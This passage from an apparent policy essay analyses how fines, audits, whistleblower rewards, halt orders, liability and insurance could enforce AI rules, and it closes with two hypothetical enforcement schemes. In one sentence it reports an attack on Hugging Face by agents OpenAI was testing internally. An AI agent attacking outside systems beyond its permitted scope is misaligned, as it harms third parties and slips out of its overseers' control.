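Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register a compliant audit with the regulator before using a tool, and the regulator to publish all the audits in one place. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a public list of large frontier developers and charge an unregistered one $10,000 a day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the list partly because developers would have to tell the government who owns them. A developer that wants secrecy may prefer to pay $3.65 million a year, but customers, journalists and employees could see that its name was missing, which would give the regulator a reason to investigate.

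Random inspection would correct New York City's practice of reviewing only companies that had published an audit. The FRONTIER Act would come close to random inspection for the largest developers by letting the government order an extra assessment at any time. Those developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, give it unredacted records and access to staff, and receive a report at least every six months. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praising the bill's "strong auditing provisions".

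The difficulty is finding enough qualified staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill devotes only one line, in its definitions, to creating the office responsible for this work. The bill charges developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the register. Congress could extend the fee to cover inspections, which would cost companies of this size very little.

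Employees often know about a breach long before inspectors do. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. A proposal from the Office of Senator Blackburn would let developers' employees report safety incidents anonymously to the Department of Homeland Security, and a bill in the Utah Legislature would protect whistleblowers and ban false statements about risk.

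Companies may fear that employees who report breaches will leak trade secrets or make false accusations. A confidential channel to the regulator would protect trade secrets, and paying rewards only for confirmed breaches would help prevent false accusations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At that rate, a $1 million fine would yield at most $300,000, probably less than a senior AI researcher would risk by speaking up. If fines stay small, rewards need a minimum that doesn't depend on the size of the fine.

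### Setting the amount and the next step

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work like coercive fines. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict it and would have to state what the developer must do to have the order lifted. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, about 28% of OpenAI's daily revenue in 2025, and willful disobedience would be a crime.

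The bill is weaker on less urgent problems. A developer has 14 days to tell its verifier how it will fix a fault, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. A developer that misses the deadline can be fined daily, but this part of the bill sets no fine for submitting a poor plan. Later regulations could require corrective action. Given how Apple met its Dutch deadline, the order should also specify which test the fix has to pass. The regulator also needs a separate charge for what the developer gained before the order.

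Delay also favors developers when rules are temporary. The audit rules in the earlier draft would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Irish regulator took longer than that to decide Meta's advertising case.

The same fixed fine can be trivial for one developer and ruinous for another. The Hawley-Blumenthal minimum is under 3% of OpenAI's daily revenue in 2025, but more than seven times the daily revenue of a company with annual sales of $50 million. The EU's AI Act avoids this by capping fines at a percentage of turnover. But a developer may have no product to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions one such developer, SSI, which was last valued at $32 billion. A fine of 3% of revenue would be zero for a company with no revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue threshold could leave such a company out of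 its "large" tier however much it spends.

A regulator could instead base the fine on development spending, which is already used to determine which companies the FRONTIER Act covers. Taking the firm's gain would be more accurate, as California has asked a court to do with OpenAI. But the gain is hard to estimate, so spending is the more practical starting point.

Fines could rise automatically, so that a firm knows in advance what continued breach will cost. New York's RAISE Act takes a small step toward this by tripling the maximum penalty after a first violation. A fixed schedule can punish an honest second mistake too heavily, and Google's debt in Russia shows how large a fine can grow if it keeps doubling. A legislature can set a ceiling, let a firm's record expire after some years without a breach, and, as Turkey did, cancel part of the debt if the firm complies.

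Several proposals would let a government stop a model altogether. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the power to block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would ban any release by a developer that hasn't joined the testing program. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but criticizes it for not covering training and internal use. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents OpenAI was testing internally, so a power over releases alone would not have applied. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would also cover development and internal use.

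A mistaken halt could cost a developer billions and deprive its customers of a useful product, and a government might use the power to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry more than theoretical. The FRONTIER Act limits the risk by ending a provisional order after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the government must justify the order, and can then go to court.

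Companies usually withdraw a harmful product without being forced. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that companies led 97 removals of harmful AI content or recalls of AI products, while regulators led 20. A regulator's power to halt a product would therefore matter mainly in the rare case where a developer refuses to withdraw it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on accepting oversight. This would work before a model existed, and the government wouldn't have to collect a fine. A developer that already had enough chips could ignore the threat for a while, but it would fall behind if its competitors kept buying better chips.

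### Concealment, paper compliance and other side effects

Penalties can give firms a reason not to look for problems. *Null Compliance* cites economic research showing that firms report on themselves only when that costs less than staying silent. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $2 million in fines and lawsuits, while hiding it would carry a 10% chance of a $10 million fine. Hiding it has an expected cost of $1 million, so the developer says nothing. The legislature could make reporting cheaper than hiding by raising the fine for hiding above $20 million or cutting the cost of reporting below $1 million.

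For hiring tools, *Null Compliance* describes the missing protection as a safe harbor, a promise that regulators won't use a published audit against the employer. This could shield an employer that knew its tool was biased, though the danger would be smaller if the safe harbor lasted only while the employer repaired the tool. New York City can't provide this protection because the main threat to employers comes from federal discrimination law, so Congress would have to.

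Heavy fines can also lead firms to comply only on paper. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports estimates that the EU's AI Act may cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs, while the largest fines reach 7% of worldwide revenue. Firms therefore have good reason to follow the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as possible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that strict duties tend to soften once a regulator publishes guidance, because a firm that follows the guidance can expect lenient treatment.

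Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of New York's audits were missing data on the race or sex of some applicants. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. The FRONTIER Act could create similar incentives, because developers would choose their own verifiers, who would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A verifier could lose its license for approving an unsafe model, but only if the government noticed. A regulator that assigned the verifiers and repeated some of their tests would have more reason to trust the results.

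Some firms will stop using a regulated product or leave a market instead of complying. When an employer stops using a hiring algorithm, the algorithm's bias is gone, but *Null Compliance* notes that nobody knows whether discrimination then rises or falls, since the people who replace the algorithm may be more biased. A frontier developer is unlikely to give up the United States or the EU, but could leave a smaller market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules could deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without making the world much safer. Smaller countries might do better to impose the same duties as a large market does.

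*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds to keep duties in proportion to risk and to what an organization can afford. The FRONTIER Act has several thresholds, and its heaviest duties start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has only a computing threshold and covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above it, so a startup that adapted a large open model could face the minimum penalty of $1 million a day. Small deployers can't inspect the tools they rent. Letting them rely on one audit paid for by the vendor would spare them most of the cost.

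Developers may also become too cautious and hold back models that would do far more good than harm. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that users may capture most of the economic value of AI. If so, users lose more from a needless delay than the developer does, and the developer has little reason to take their loss into account. Fines for skipping a specific test are less likely to have this effect than fines for any bad outcome, because a developer can be sure of avoiding them by running the test.

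### Supervision, liability and insurance

A regulator could rely mainly on cooperation. Developers know far more about their models than any official, and they may speak more freely to a supervisor who isn't building a case against them. In the EU, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to hand over descriptions of a model's design, evaluations and safeguards on request. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the European Commission has indicated that following the code may reduce a company's fine. *From Turing to Tomorrow* calls for a British regulator with expertise and supervisory powers.

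Cooperative supervision suits a field in which nobody is sure which precautions work. But a supervisor who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to challenge it, and firms in other industries cooperate partly because they could face heavier sanctions if they don't. *From Turing to Tomorrow* therefore includes enforcement powers in its proposal. Regulators can replace most fines with cooperation, but they probably still need to be able to threaten fines.

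Under liability, unlike a system of fines, the people a firm has harmed bring the case and the payment depends on the damage, so the regulator doesn't have to guess the right fine in advance. A House Democrat has proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Senate negotiators' draft would create a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

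But rejected applicants can't sue if they don't know that software scored their applications, and liability gives firms another reason to hide bad results. Liability is also limited in the same way as a fine for a catastrophe, since the developer in the example could lose only $20 billion of the $100 billion.

Compulsory insurance would partly close that gap. If an insurer had to cover $10 billion of damage and put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000, it would charge at least $10 million a year. A developer that convinced the insurer it had halved the risk would save about $5 million a year, whether or not an accident occurred. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. They might charge far too little, refuse to sell cover, or exclude the worst cases. Insurance could supplement penalties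 for missing precautions, but it would be a poor replacement.

### Two model schemes

Both schemes and all the amounts in them are hypothetical. The first is for a city where 5,000 employers use software that scores job applicants, and each could save $50,000 a year by skipping the audit.

1. Every employer registers its software and either files an audit or explains why it needs none. Vendors give the city their customer lists.
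2. The city publishes the audits and keeps the old ones. Small employers may file the vendor's audit.
3. Inspectors choose 500 employers at random each year and check the past 12 months.
4. An employer that didn't register, or lied, owes $1,500 for every day of breach.
5. An employer that registered but made an honest mistake gets 30 days to fix it. After that it owes $3,000 a day, and after another 90 days it must stop using the tool.

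A full year of breach costs $547,500 under the fourth rule. With a 10% chance of inspection, the expected fine is $54,750, slightly more than the employer saves. The rule's daily rate is the maximum New York already has, so the improvement comes from the inspections. The scheme would still fail with employers who fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the fine.

The second scheme is national and covers frontier developers. In its example, a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI development gains $25 million, or about $3.6 million a day, by releasing a model a week early.

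1. Developers register before training a model above a set size. Coverage depends on computing power and spending, not revenue.
2. The regulator assigns each developer a verifier, paid from a levy on the industry, who can inspect internal testing without notice.
3. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours pays no fine for the incident itself. One that hides it pays at least $50 million.
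4. A developer that skips a required precaution pays twice its estimated gain, which is enough if the verifier catches more than half of such breaches.
5. If it then disobeys a dated order, it owes 20% of its average daily spending, or about $5.5 million a day. The rate doubles after 30 days and then stays there.
6. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the regulator can halt it for 45 days, with a prompt hearing.
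7. Developers carry insurance for the first $10 billion of damage to others.

The daily fine exceeds the company's daily gain, so the company no longer profits from delay once the regulator has issued an order. The fourth rule is less certain because it depends on an estimate of the gain and on a verifier who can recognize a missing precaution.
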